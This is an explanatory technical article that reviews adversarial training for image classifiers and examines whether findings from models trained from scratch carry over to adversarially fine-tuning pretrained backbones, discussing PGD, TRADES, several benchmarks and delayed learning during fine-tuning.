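# Why results from training adversarially robust vision models from scratch may not transfer to fine-tuning pretrained backbones

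## Adversarial training and the two places it can start

An adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation chosen to make a machine-learning model err. With image classifiers, the change is often too faint for a person to see. Adversarial training is the most successful practical defense so far. At each step, it generates adversarial examples against the current model and trains the model to classify them correctly.

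Most of what researchers know about adversarial training comes from networks trained from scratch, meaning from random weights. Practitioners now usually take a network pretrained on a large image collection and adapt it to their own, much smaller task. Adapting it with adversarial training is called adversarial fine-tuning, or robust fine-tuning in many papers. A loss, architecture or schedule that worked best from random weights may not work best for fine-tuning. Finding out requires examining what adversarial training computes and what else changes with the starting point.

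### The budget, in pixel levels

A digital image usually stores each color value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to the range from 0 to 1, so a change of one level becomes 1/255. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make to any single value. The perturbation δ must therefore satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of δ. With ε = 4/255, an attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 116 to 124; with ε = 8/255, the range is 112 to 128. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet et al., 2025) describes these two budgets as the common targets, the first moderate and the second high. Older papers write 8/255 as 8 or 0.031.

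A perturbation limit of 4/255 applies to each value in an image separately, so an attacker can change every value by that much at once. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why this matters with a linear model, which scores an image x by the product w·x. If each value can change by at most ε, the perturbation that raises the score most is ε·sign(w). For an image with n values and weights of average magnitude m, it raises the score by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. A 224×224 color image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as the 3,072 in a 32×32 image. The average weight may differ between image sizes, so this ratio doesn't predict how much more damage the attack does, but a limit of 4/255 allows a different attack at each size.

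### Classic adversarial training

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the problem as a minimization with a maximization inside it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer minimization is the training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

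Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Each attack step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced earlier by Goodfellow and colleagues, is the special case with one step from the clean image and α = ε. A training step runs the attack on a batch of images, computes the loss on the perturbed images, and updates the weights as usual.

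Most of the compute in adversarial training goes to the attack, because each PGD step needs its own gradient computation. Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025) used ten steps in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a benchmark of 1,440 fine-tuning configurations, and estimated that this took about ten times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two levels each and a budget of eight levels. Their wide residual network reached 87.3% clean accuracy (on unperturbed test images). Its robust accuracy (on attacked images) was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Because these scores differ for the same network and budget, a robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation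 of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, addressed this problem with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model or dataset. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

### TRADES and the clean term

The main rival to the classic loss starts from a simple identity. A classifier can fail on an attacked image because it was wrong about the original anyway, or because it was right but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, therefore split robust error into clean error plus "boundary error" and built a loss, TRADES, with one term for each:

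$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for the clean and perturbed images, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. It doesn't use the label and penalizes only the change in predictions. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a small residual network, raising β from 0.1 to 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% to 81.7% and raised robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% to 50.6%. A wider network with β = 6 reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy.

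Classic adversarial training computes the loss only on perturbed images, so the network learns to classify clean images indirectly, by learning the harder task. Earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues had given clean and perturbed images half the loss each. The difference matters in a new way in fine-tuning, where the network has to learn a new set of classes and resistance to attack at the same time. TRADES includes a loss on clean images, which gives the network a direct signal about the classes from the first step, however badly the attack disrupts its predictions.

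Implementations of TRADES also differ. Heuillet and colleagues fixed β at 1, reasoning that classic adversarial training has no such parameter and that tuning one would be unfair. They also built the training attack by maximizing cross-entropy, whereas Zhang and colleagues maximized the divergence itself. Both decisions make the comparison between losses cleaner within the benchmark, but they also mean that the benchmark tests a milder version of TRADES than the one that reached 56.6% from scratch.

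### Backbone, head and what gets updated

A pretrained classifier f(x) = h(g(x)) has two parts. The backbone g turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The head h, usually a single linear layer followed by a softmax, turns the features into class probabilities. The old head outputs the classes of the old task, so practitioners replace it with a new one, normally with random weights.

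They then choose how much of the network to train. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, backbone and head. Linear probing trains only the head and leaves the backbone frozen. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning updates a small set of weights along with the head. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, compared full fine-tuning and linear probing with four methods of this intermediate kind:

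- updating only the bias terms;
- inserting small trainable modules, called adapters, into each layer;
- adding low-rank matrices to the attention weights (LoRA);
- adding trainable tokens to the input of each layer (visual prompt tuning).

All six cases use the same adversarial objective and run the attack through the whole network. They differ only in which weights are trained. A linear probe can reweight features, but it cannot repair features that a perturbation has disrupted.

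So the backbone's pretraining matters. A standard backbone was pretrained without adversarial examples, and a robust backbone was pretrained with them. Hua and colleagues, for instance, used robust backbones pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs, against three-step PGD at 4/255. Robust pretraining takes a lot of compute, and Ngnawé and colleagues observe that nearly all widely used public backbones are standard. Of the 40 backbones in the benchmark by Heuillet and colleagues, five are robust. "Starting from a pretrained model" therefore covers two quite different situations, because a robust backbone has already been through long adversarial training on other images.

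### What changes along with the starting weights

These algorithms don't require random initial weights. The TRADES pseudocode initializes the network either randomly or "with pre-trained configuration", and the remaining lines are the same for both. In practice, though, many other conditions change along with the starting weights.

| | Training from scratch | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
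| Starting weights | Random throughout | Pretrained backbone, standard or robust |
| Head | Random, on random features | Random, on trained features |
| Training images | 50,000 (CIFAR-10) to over a million (ImageNet) | 1,020 to 6,922 (Heuillet and colleagues) |
| Resolution | 32×32 for CIFAR-10, usually 224×224 for ImageNet | 224×224 |
| Epochs (passes over the data) | 100 on CIFAR-10 (Zhang and colleagues) | 5 or 50 (Heuillet and colleagues); 20 to 60 (Hua and colleagues) |
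| Learning rate | 0.1 (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.0005 before scaling by batch size, for full fine-tuning (Hua and colleagues) |

The number of perturbed images processed in training is the dataset size times the number of epochs. The CIFAR-10 runs of Zhang and colleagues processed five million perturbed images in batches of 128, or about 39,000 weight updates. Flowers-102, the smallest dataset in the fine-tuning benchmark, has 1,020 training images, so fifty epochs produce 51,000 perturbed images. Because the stated batch size is 1,042, each epoch is a single update. With only fifty updates, the network's final state must come mostly from pretraining, and there is little time to recover from a bad start.

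The learning rates call for more caution because the optimizers differ. Hua and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each weight's step. Comparisons within their own search are more informative. With a random head, the best base rate for full fine-tuning was 0.0005 on all five of their datasets, while linear probing did best with rates between 0.05 and 1. An untrained head on trained features can tolerate, and may need, far larger steps than the backbone. This conflict does not arise in the same form when training from scratch, because all layers start untrained. Heuillet and colleagues addressed it by using separate learning rates for the backbone and head.

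Fine-tuning studies tend to use small datasets, but fine-tuning does not require them. Hua and colleagues, for example, also fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, enlarging its images to fit the backbone. Using the same dataset as a from-scratch study still does not make the comparison clean. Hua and colleagues fully fine-tuned a robust Swin backbone, a vision transformer, and reached 59.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% training from scratch at the same perturbation budget. Pretraining may well explain much of the gap, but the architecture, resolution, optimizer and number of attack steps also differed. Measuring the effect of pretraining would require an experiment that holds those fixed and changes only the initial weights.

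### Three senses of "transfer"

Heuillet and colleagues warn that training dynamics observed from scratch do not necessarily transfer to fine-tuning. They cite a 2019 study by Kornblith, Shlens and Le of how well ImageNet models adapt to other tasks, but that study covered ordinary rather than adversarial training, so the warning is a good reason to check and not yet a finding. In the same benchmark, they report that TRADES beats classic adversarial training overall in fine-tuning, as earlier work had found from scratch. This result is compatible with the warning, because the ranking of the two methods could transfer even if their training dynamics do not.

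Three kinds of results might transfer from training from scratch to fine-tuning. The first is the accuracy reached. Let A(d) be the robust accuracy that a design d, such as a given loss on a given architecture, reaches from scratch, and let B(d) be the robust accuracy it reaches in fine-tuning on the same task. Accuracy transfers if B(d) is close to A(d). The second is the ranking of design choices, which transfers if B(d) > B(d′) when A(d) > A(d′). The third is the behavior during training: when accuracy begins to rise, whether it later falls again, and how a larger budget affects the run.

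The ranking of designs can stay the same even if every accuracy drops by thirty points, so a stable ranking is not enough to predict accuracy. If every design's accuracy transferred exactly, the ranking would too, but real agreement is approximate, and competing designs are often within a few points of each other, so their order can change. Neither rankings nor final accuracies show how learning progressed during training. For example, Ngnawé and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned adversarially from standard backbones can spend many epochs learning almost nothing about the new task.

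Rankings of methods can also depend on whether the pretrained backbone is standard or robust. Hua and colleagues compared six fine-tuning methods on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects. For both architectures they tried, full fine-tuning gave the highest robust accuracy of the six when the backbone was standard and the lowest when it was robust. A claim that a ranking transfers to fine-tuning therefore needs to specify the backbone.

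Which sense of transfer matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two losses needs only the ranking to hold. Someone who has promised a client 50% robust accuracy needs the number itself to hold. An engineer who abandons any run that stays flat for five epochs is relying on the training behavior to hold.

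## Benchmarks of fine-tuned models set against benchmarks of models trained from scratch

Benchmarks are better suited to testing whether rankings transfer than whether training behavior does, because they mainly produce rankings. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, Heuillet and colleagues compare their fine-tuning results with three earlier benchmarks, which they describe as studies of training from scratch. They report that some design choices kept their advantage in fine-tuning and others lost it. Whether this difference between fine-tuning and training from scratch is real depends on what the earlier studies measured and whether their models started from random weights.

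Most of the disagreement between the benchmarks concerns architecture. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the image, so each layer combines nearby pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to let each patch draw on all the others. Hybrids use both convolution and attention.

### Transformers against CNNs, 2021 to 2022

In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 architectures on ImageNet without adversarial training, each for 100 epochs with the same data augmentation and learning-rate schedule. Transformers resisted adversarial attacks best and CNNs worst, while CNNs did better on natural corruptions such as noise and blur. The transformer ViT-B/16 had a worst-case robustness of 22.3% at the smallest attack budgets (0.5/255 for the ℓ∞ norm). This fell to 0.06% at 2/255 and to zero at 8/255. The order of models could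 also change with the budget. The transformer DeiT beat the CNN ResNeXt at 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255.

Tang and colleagues tried adversarial training on only a few architectures. Clean accuracy fell much more for ResNet-50 (from 76.3% to 57.8%) than for ViT-B/16 (from 66.6% to 60.1%), which is limited evidence in favor of transformers. Tang and colleagues don't say that training began from random weights, but they treat pretraining on a larger ImageNet collection as a separate technique to switch on or off, which implies that the main runs didn't use it.

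In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked publicly available networks of mixed origins, again without adversarial training. At ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel level, the transformer ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and a ResNet-50 kept 13.2%. At ε = 0.01, about two and a half levels, almost every network's accuracy fell to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gap to fine detail in the image. When they kept only the high-frequency part of a perturbation, at ε = 0.01, ViT-B/16 still classified 33.4% of images correctly and the ResNet-50 3.3%.

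Several of these transformers were pretrained on 14 million images and most of the CNNs had no pretraining, so this was not a comparison of models trained from scratch. Pretraining probably doesn't explain the gap, since two CNNs with even larger pretraining sets were no more robust than the rest. In the paper's one experiment with adversarial training, the transformer also started from ImageNet weights, because transformers hardly converge on a dataset as small as CIFAR-10. After 20 epochs of TRADES at 8/255, the transformer reached 49.2% accuracy under AutoAttack and a wide residual network reached 49.3%. This was a small adversarial fine-tuning experiment in which the transformer had no advantage over a large CNN, although Heuillet and colleagues cite the paper as a from-scratch benchmark.

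Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, came closest to a controlled test. They adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size, DeiT-S, on ImageNet at 4/255. They used no outside data, which implies that both models started from random weights. Under AutoAttack, the transformer scored 35.50% and the ResNet 26.4%. Replacing the ResNet's activation function, ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with the smooth GELU that transformers use raised its score to 35.51%, so the nine-point gap had come from a component that either architecture could use.

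Bai and colleagues' transformer was also sensitive to its training recipe. With its usual heavy data augmentation, adversarial training collapsed and left about 4% robust accuracy under five-step PGD. Phasing the augmentation in over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. Transformers were still clearly more accurate than CNNs on unusual images that no attacker had altered, which Bai and colleagues attributed to attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) disputes that explanation and identifies other helpful parts of the transformer design.

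Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) made the widest comparison under adversarial training in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*. They trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, then also tested them on attacks that limit the perturbation's Euclidean length (ℓ2) or the sum of its absolute changes (ℓ1). CNNs did best under the ℓ∞ limit used in training. ResNet reached 45.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 38.2% for the transformer PVTv2. But Liu and colleagues ranked the models by worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the model withstands every attack. On that measure, PVTv2 came first with 33.5%, the hybrid CoAtNet second with 32.2%, and ResNet eighteenth with 14.3%.

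They suggest that CNNs overfit to the kind of attack they train on. This is supported by an experiment in which shrinking PVTv2's patches, which makes it work more locally, like a CNN, raised its ℓ∞ accuracy from 38.2% to 46.6% but cut its worst-case accuracy from 33.5% to 21.1%. They also suggest that transformers' sparser weights help, but a penalty that made ResNet's weights sparser improved it by only about two points. On ImageNet, which has far more data, the gap in worst-case accuracy was narrower, with a transformer at 24.8% and a ResNet at 20.1%.

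Liu and colleagues don't state the starting weights in the main paper. With ordinary training, their ViT reached 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and their ResNet reached 95.6%. We would expect a gap like that if the transformer had learned from only 50,000 images, so training probably started from random weights.

| Study | Adversarial training? | Starting weights | Better against adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
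| Tang and colleagues | Only for a few models | Random, by implication | Transformers, at very small budgets |
| Shao and colleagues, main comparison | No | Mixed public checkpoints | Transformers, at very small budgets |
| Shao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Yes, 8/255 | ImageNet weights for the transformer | Tie with a wide CNN |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes, 4/255 | Random, by implication | Tie, once both use GELU |
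| Liu and colleagues | Yes, 8/255 | Probably random | CNNs under ℓ∞, transformers on the worst case |

The evidence that transformers are more robust was therefore strong only for networks with no defense, at perturbation budgets well below 4/255. Among adversarially trained networks, it depended on how Liu and colleagues combined several attacks into one score.

### How the fine-tuning benchmark works

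Heuillet and colleagues released a benchmark in August 2025 that covers 40 backbones from 19 architectures, with 5 to 90 million parameters. The ranking tables list 18 backbones as attention-based, 16 as convolutional and 6 as hybrid. Twenty-six had ordinary supervised pretraining in one or more stages, and five had robust pretraining. The other nine were pretrained at least partly without class labels, some of them on images paired with captions.

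Each backbone was trained with both classic adversarial training and TRADES under three protocols: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs. The six datasets contain everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite images of land use. Each configuration ran once per dataset, for a total of 1,440 runs. Testing each run under five conditions gives 7,200 accuracy measurements.

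The five test conditions are:

- clean images;
- AutoAttack under ℓ∞ at 4/255;
- AutoAttack under ℓ2, with a limit of 2.0;
- AutoAttack under ℓ1, with a limit of 75;
- common corruptions such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, at medium strength.

Heuillet and colleagues describe the test conditions as unseen in training, but the training attack also used ℓ∞ at 4/255. The test may also be weaker than the full AutoAttack. According to the appendix, an iterator moves to the next perturbation with each test image, which would mean that each image is tested against only one of AutoAttack's four attacks.

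Two scores summarize the results for each of the 80 pairs of backbone and loss. The sum score adds up a pair's accuracies over six datasets and five conditions, so its maximum is 30. The Borda score ranks the pairs within each of the 30 combinations of dataset and condition and gives a pair one point for every place above the bottom. High accuracy on any combination raises the sum score, but a high Borda score requires a pair to outrank others consistently.

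These are the ten best pairs after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, in Borda order. All ten used TRADES.

| Rank | Backbone | Type | Pretraining | Borda score | Sum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | ImageNet-22k | 2,281 | 19.79 |
| 2 | CoAtNet-2 | Hybrid | ImageNet-12k, then 1k | 2,127 | 18.74 |
| 3 | CoAtNet-2 | Hybrid | ImageNet-12k | 2,116 | 18.87 |
| 4 | ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | Image–caption pairs | 2,067 | 19.40 |
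| 5 | ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 2,001 | 17.02 |
| 6 | EVA-02 Base | Attention | ImageNet-22k, without labels | 1,995 | 17.60 |
| 7 | ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | Image–caption pairs | 1,992 | 18.24 |
| 8 | Swin-Base | Attention | ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 1,990 | 18.05 |
| 9 | ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | ImageNet-1k, robust | 1,974 | 16.63 |
| 10 | ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | ImageNet-1k | 1,938 | 16.42 |

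ImageNet-1k is the usual ImageNet collection; the 12k and 22k versions are larger and have more classes. The winner's Borda score means it placed about fourth of 80 on average. Its sum score of 19.79 is equivalent to an average accuracy of 66%, but this is not a robust accuracy, because two of the five conditions involve no attacker. Its average accuracy on the three adversarial conditions must be at least 43%, which is what it would be if the model scored 100% on the other two.

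### TRADES keeps its lead

TRADES had the higher Borda score for 31 of the 40 backbones after 50 epochs. The nine that did better with classic adversarial training were all weak, with none placing higher than 36th. TRADES won more often on larger backbones, scoring higher for 3 of the 7 small ones, 11 of the 14 medium ones and 17 of the 19 large ones. Heuillet and colleagues report that TRADES helped convolutional and hybrid backbones most and made little average difference for attention-based ones, though it still won for 15 of those 18.

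They present this as confirmation of a from-scratch result and cite Liu and colleagues for it. In their main paper, however, Liu and colleagues report that TRADES produced a similar pattern across architectures, and they don't rank it above classic adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 experiment by Shao and colleagues is better evidence. With TRADES, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.4% to 44.9% for a ResNet-18, from 48.4% to 49.3% for a wide residual network, and from 47.6% to 49.2% for the fine-tuned transformer.

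The two sets of benchmarks agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. For the winning ConvNeXt, changing the loss from classic to TRADES raised the sum score from 15.99 to 19.79, or nearly 13 points of average accuracy. Some of that gain may come from clean accuracy, because β was fixed at 1, and TRADES puts more weight on clean images at that value than at the higher values common in from-scratch work. Clean accuracy counts directly in one of the benchmark's conditions and indirectly in another, since accuracy on corrupted images closely followed clean accuracy. The rankings pool all five conditions, so they support TRADES as the better overall choice in this benchmark but don't show how much of its lead came from resisting attacks.

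Heuillet and colleagues conclude that switching losses between pretraining and fine-tuning can help, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Among robust backbones, the best configuration switched losses on five of the six datasets. But all five robust backbones had classic adversarial pretraining, so switching always meant using TRADES, and a benefit of switching can't be separated from the general advantage of TRADES. They report a p-value of 0.041, yet if switching and keeping the same loss were equally likely to win, switching would win on five or more of six datasets 11% of the time.

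### CNNs lead, mostly because of ConvNeXt

A convolutional backbone performed best on each of the six datasets, which Heuillet and colleagues see as a challenge to the growing interest in attention. But "convolutional" is a loose category, because 11 of the 16 convolutional backbones are versions of ConvNeXt, which borrows heavily from transformers. It uses larger filters, patch-like processing of the input and the GELU activation that closed the gap for Bai and colleagues. With TRADES and ImageNet-1k pretraining, the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny had a sum score of 15.60, while ResNet-50, an older CNN of similar size, had 8.87. The small CNN EfficientNet-B0 ranked last.

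Attention-based backbones vary just as much. The fairest comparison is between large backbones pretrained on the same data, ImageNet-22k followed by ImageNet-1k. With TRADES, Swin-Base scored 18.05, ConvNeXt-Base 17.02 and ViT-Base 7.77. On Borda score, ConvNeXt led Swin by 2,001 to 1,990. With pretraining matched, a good transformer and a good CNN perform about equally, and the choice of transformer affects results far more than the choice between the two families.

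None of the three from-scratch comparisons in which the researchers controlled the training included ConvNeXt, which dates from 2022. Shao and colleagues did test it, but without adversarial training, and its accuracy was only 15.9% at ε = 0.001. So nobody could have predicted ConvNeXt's win in the fine-tuning benchmark from the earlier rankings of adversarially trained models, and the win doesn't contradict those rankings.

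Much of the apparent reversal between the two benchmarks comes from how each combines its conditions rather than from whether training started from pretrained weights. Liu and colleagues ranked models by their worst case, while the sum score is in effect an average. Their CIFAR-10 results cover the same five kinds of condition as the sum score (clean images, common corruptions and all three norms), so they can be averaged in the same way. PVTv2 then gets 53.0%, CoAtNet 52.8% and the wide residual network 52.3%. The gap between PVTv2 and the wide residual network is less than one point on this average, compared with almost 13 points in the worst case.

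### Hybrids do well, with few examples

CoAtNet, a hybrid of convolution and attention, came second of 20 in the worst-case ranking by Liu and colleagues, and a larger version took second and third place in the fine-tuning benchmark. This is the clearest case of one architecture doing well under both kinds of training. It is weaker evidence for hybrids as a class, because CvT, another hybrid, came last of the 20.

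The fine-tuned hybrids were just as uneven. With TRADES, the small backbones CoaT-Tiny and EdgeNeXt ranked 18th and 23rd, ahead of many larger networks, while MobileViT, also small, ranked 76th. CoaT-Tiny fell to 62nd with classic adversarial training. Heuillet and colleagues classify EdgeNeXt as convolutional in their list of architectures but as a hybrid in their rankings, and their conclusion that hybrids are the best small option depends partly on counting it as a hybrid.

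Heuillet and colleagues also compare the groups by mean absolute correlation, which measures whether configurations that do well under one condition also do well under the others. Hybrids scored 0.87, attention-based backbones 0.82 and convolutional ones 0.74, and the researchers take this as a sign that hybrids generalize well across perturbations. But the measure shows how consistent the ordering is within a group, not how accurate the group is. A group with widely spread scores tends to keep the same order under every condition, and the hybrids' sum scores range from 4.9 to 18.9.

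### Robust backbones win when little can change

Under the two restricted protocols, robust backbones took the top four places after 5 epochs of full fine-tuning and the top eight in linear probing. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best robust backbone ranked ninth.

Five epochs is very little training here. It amounts to 5 weight updates on the flowers dataset and about 35 on the cars dataset, the largest. Linear probing leaves the backbone untouched. In both cases, nearly all the robustness has to come from pretraining, so a robust backbone has an obvious advantage. The resulting accuracy was low, however. The best sum score was 7.73 after 5 epochs and 9.13 in linear probing, or average accuracies of 26% and 30%, against 66% after 50 epochs. (Heuillet and colleagues write that the 50-epoch winner scored 61% and 53% higher than these. Those figures are how far the restricted protocols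 fell short; the winner's score was 2.6 and 2.2 times as high.)

At such low accuracies the Borda score can mislead. EfficientNet-B0 with TRADES came tenth in linear probing with a sum score of 0.54, while a classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 0.55 if the classes were equally common. Attacks can't change a constant answer, so that classifier would stay at about 1% accuracy and gain Borda points over better classifiers whose accuracy falls to zero under attack. By sum score, robust backbones still ranked first under both restricted protocols, but they no longer took all the top places. In linear probing, standard EVA-02, Swin and ConvNeXt backbones took the next three. The sum score has the opposite bias, because a frozen standard backbone can get most of its total from clean and corrupted images.

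The ninth place after 50 epochs needs a closer look as well. All eight configurations above it used backbones with more pretraining data than ImageNet-1k, and the five robust backbones had only ImageNet-1k. Each has a standard counterpart with the same architecture and the same pretraining images. Dividing the sum scores by 30 gives these average accuracies after 50 epochs:

| Architecture | TRADES, robust | TRADES, standard | Classic, robust | Classic, standard |
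|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 55.4% | 54.7% | 45.9% | 48.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.0% | 52.0% | 35.4% | 47.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 32.8% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 26.3% |
| DeiT-Small | 44.0% | 22.9% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| ViT-Base | 30.9% | 41.7% | 25.8% | 37.7% |

The robust backbone won five of the ten comparisons and lost five, often by a wide margin. With 50 epochs and the same pretraining images, this benchmark therefore gives no general reason to prefer either kind of backbone. Robust pretraining greatly helped DeiT-Small but greatly hurt ViT-Base. The pretraining recipes also differed in other ways, so even these pairs don't isolate the effect of adversarial pretraining, which later experiments on starting weights try to do.

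### The missing from-scratch arm

Heuillet and colleagues trained no models from scratch, so any comparison with earlier work is between papers that also differ in datasets, budgets, architectures and tuning. Any of these differences could change how the methods rank. Bai and colleagues gained nine points by changing the activation function and forty by changing the augmentation schedule, with the same starting weights.

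Hyperparameter tuning is the most careful part of the fine-tuning benchmark, with a separate search for each configuration, limited to 140 minutes. Slower networks completed fewer trials in that time, which put large backbones at a disadvantage, and probably TRADES too, since it needs predictions on both clean and perturbed images. Both still came out ahead, so the time limit can't explain their success. Its effect on CNNs and transformers of similar size is less clear. The search also judged each trial on only a quarter of the validation images. For the land-use dataset that is 63 images, so a single run can easily favor the wrong setting. Small differences in the final ranking therefore deserve little weight.

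The warning that training dynamics may not transfer is based on *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* by Kornblith, Shlens and Le, which compared 16 networks on 12 datasets. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on the new tasks, both with frozen features and after full fine-tuning. The pretrained features were less general. Some regularization methods that improved ImageNet accuracy made frozen features worse, and on two fine-grained datasets, of cars and aircraft, pretraining brought little benefit over a random start. The study supports the view that pretraining can help less than expected, but it mostly found that architecture rankings carry over under ordinary training.

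Five architecture families appear both in Liu and colleagues' work and in the fine-tuning benchmark with ImageNet-1k pretraining, so their rankings can be roughly compared. The table gives average accuracy over the five kinds of condition. The fine-tuned versions are small or medium-sized.

| Architecture | From scratch, classic | Fine-tuned, classic | Fine-tuned, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAtNet | 52.8% | 24.5% | 44.0% |
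| ViT | 51.8% | 9.1% | 30.5% |
| Swin | 50.0% | 34.4% | 33.3% |
| ResNet | 49.2% | 26.3% | 29.6% |
| MobileViT | 49.1% | 16.4% | 18.8% |

The order and spread of the scores are informative, but their absolute levels aren't comparable because the datasets and budgets differ. Of the ten pairs of architectures, nine have the same order from scratch and after fine-tuning with TRADES. Only five do after fine-tuning with classic adversarial training, the loss used to train the from-scratch models, and five is what we would expect by chance. These are single runs on five architectures, and some of the from-scratch gaps are tiny, so the counts could easily shift by a pair or two.

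The difference in spread is harder to dismiss. The best and worst of the five architectures are less than four points apart when trained from scratch but about 25 points apart after fine-tuning with either loss, so the choice of backbone matters much more than the from-scratch results suggest. The choice of loss also affects the ranking more in fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues, training from scratch, found much the same pattern across architectures when they switched from classic adversarial training to TRADES. In fine-tuning, the same switch moves CoAtNet from third to first of the five and more than triples ViT's average accuracy.

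## Experiments on training dynamics: delayed learning from standard backbones

The benchmarks score a network only at the end of training, so a poor score doesn't show whether the network learned slowly throughout or learned nothing for most of the run. Ngnawé and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tracked adversarial fine-tuning epoch by epoch and found that, with a standard backbone and a fixed perturbation budget, a network can stay near chance accuracy for half the run or more before it starts to learn the new task.

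The experiments used six standard backbones. Four had ordinary supervised pretraining: the transformers ViT-Base and Swin-Base, and the CNNs ConvNeXt-Base and ResNet-50. The other two were a ViT and a ConvNeXt pretrained with CLIP, which uses images paired with captions. Each run fine-tuned the whole model with classic adversarial training for 50 epochs, on either Caltech256 or one of four datasets of closely related classes: CUB (200 bird species), Stanford Dogs (120 breeds), Stanford Cars (196 models) and FGVC-Aircraft (100 variants). The attack was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with seven steps in training and ten in testing. The experiments ran all six backbones at perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, and also ran Swin and ViT at every budget from 1/255 to 9/255 in steps of 1/255.

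### A late start

Ngnawé and colleagues compared these runs with standard fine-tuning, which uses no attack. They use "suboptimal transfer" for cases where adversarial fine-tuning ends with much lower clean accuracy than standard fine-tuning, from mild losses to complete failures. Even at a budget of 1/255, clean accuracy was up to 14% lower, and at 4/255 it was at least 10% lower. At 4/255, Swin still reached 80.0% clean accuracy on Caltech256 and 60.2% on Cars, but only 7.7% on Aircraft. ViT reached 68.1%, 12.7% and 6.4% on the same datasets.

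The training curves show that accuracy is lost to a delay in learning. In standard fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch, but in adversarial fine-tuning it stays flat at first. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the delay as the first epoch with clean validation accuracy above 5%. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy passed this threshold near epoch 10 on Caltech256, near epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Larger budgets lengthened the delay, and some runs never passed 5%.

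The loss curves for Swin on Cars suggest that the network predicts much the same thing for every image before it starts to learn. For about the first 20 epochs, its loss on clean images was nearly the same as its loss on attacked ones. This would happen if its predictions hardly depended on the input, because an attack could then do little to change them. Standard fine-tuning instead lowered the clean loss while the adversarial loss rose. This fits an earlier finding by Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2024), in *AUTOLORA*, that the clean and adversarial objectives pull the weights in diverging directions.

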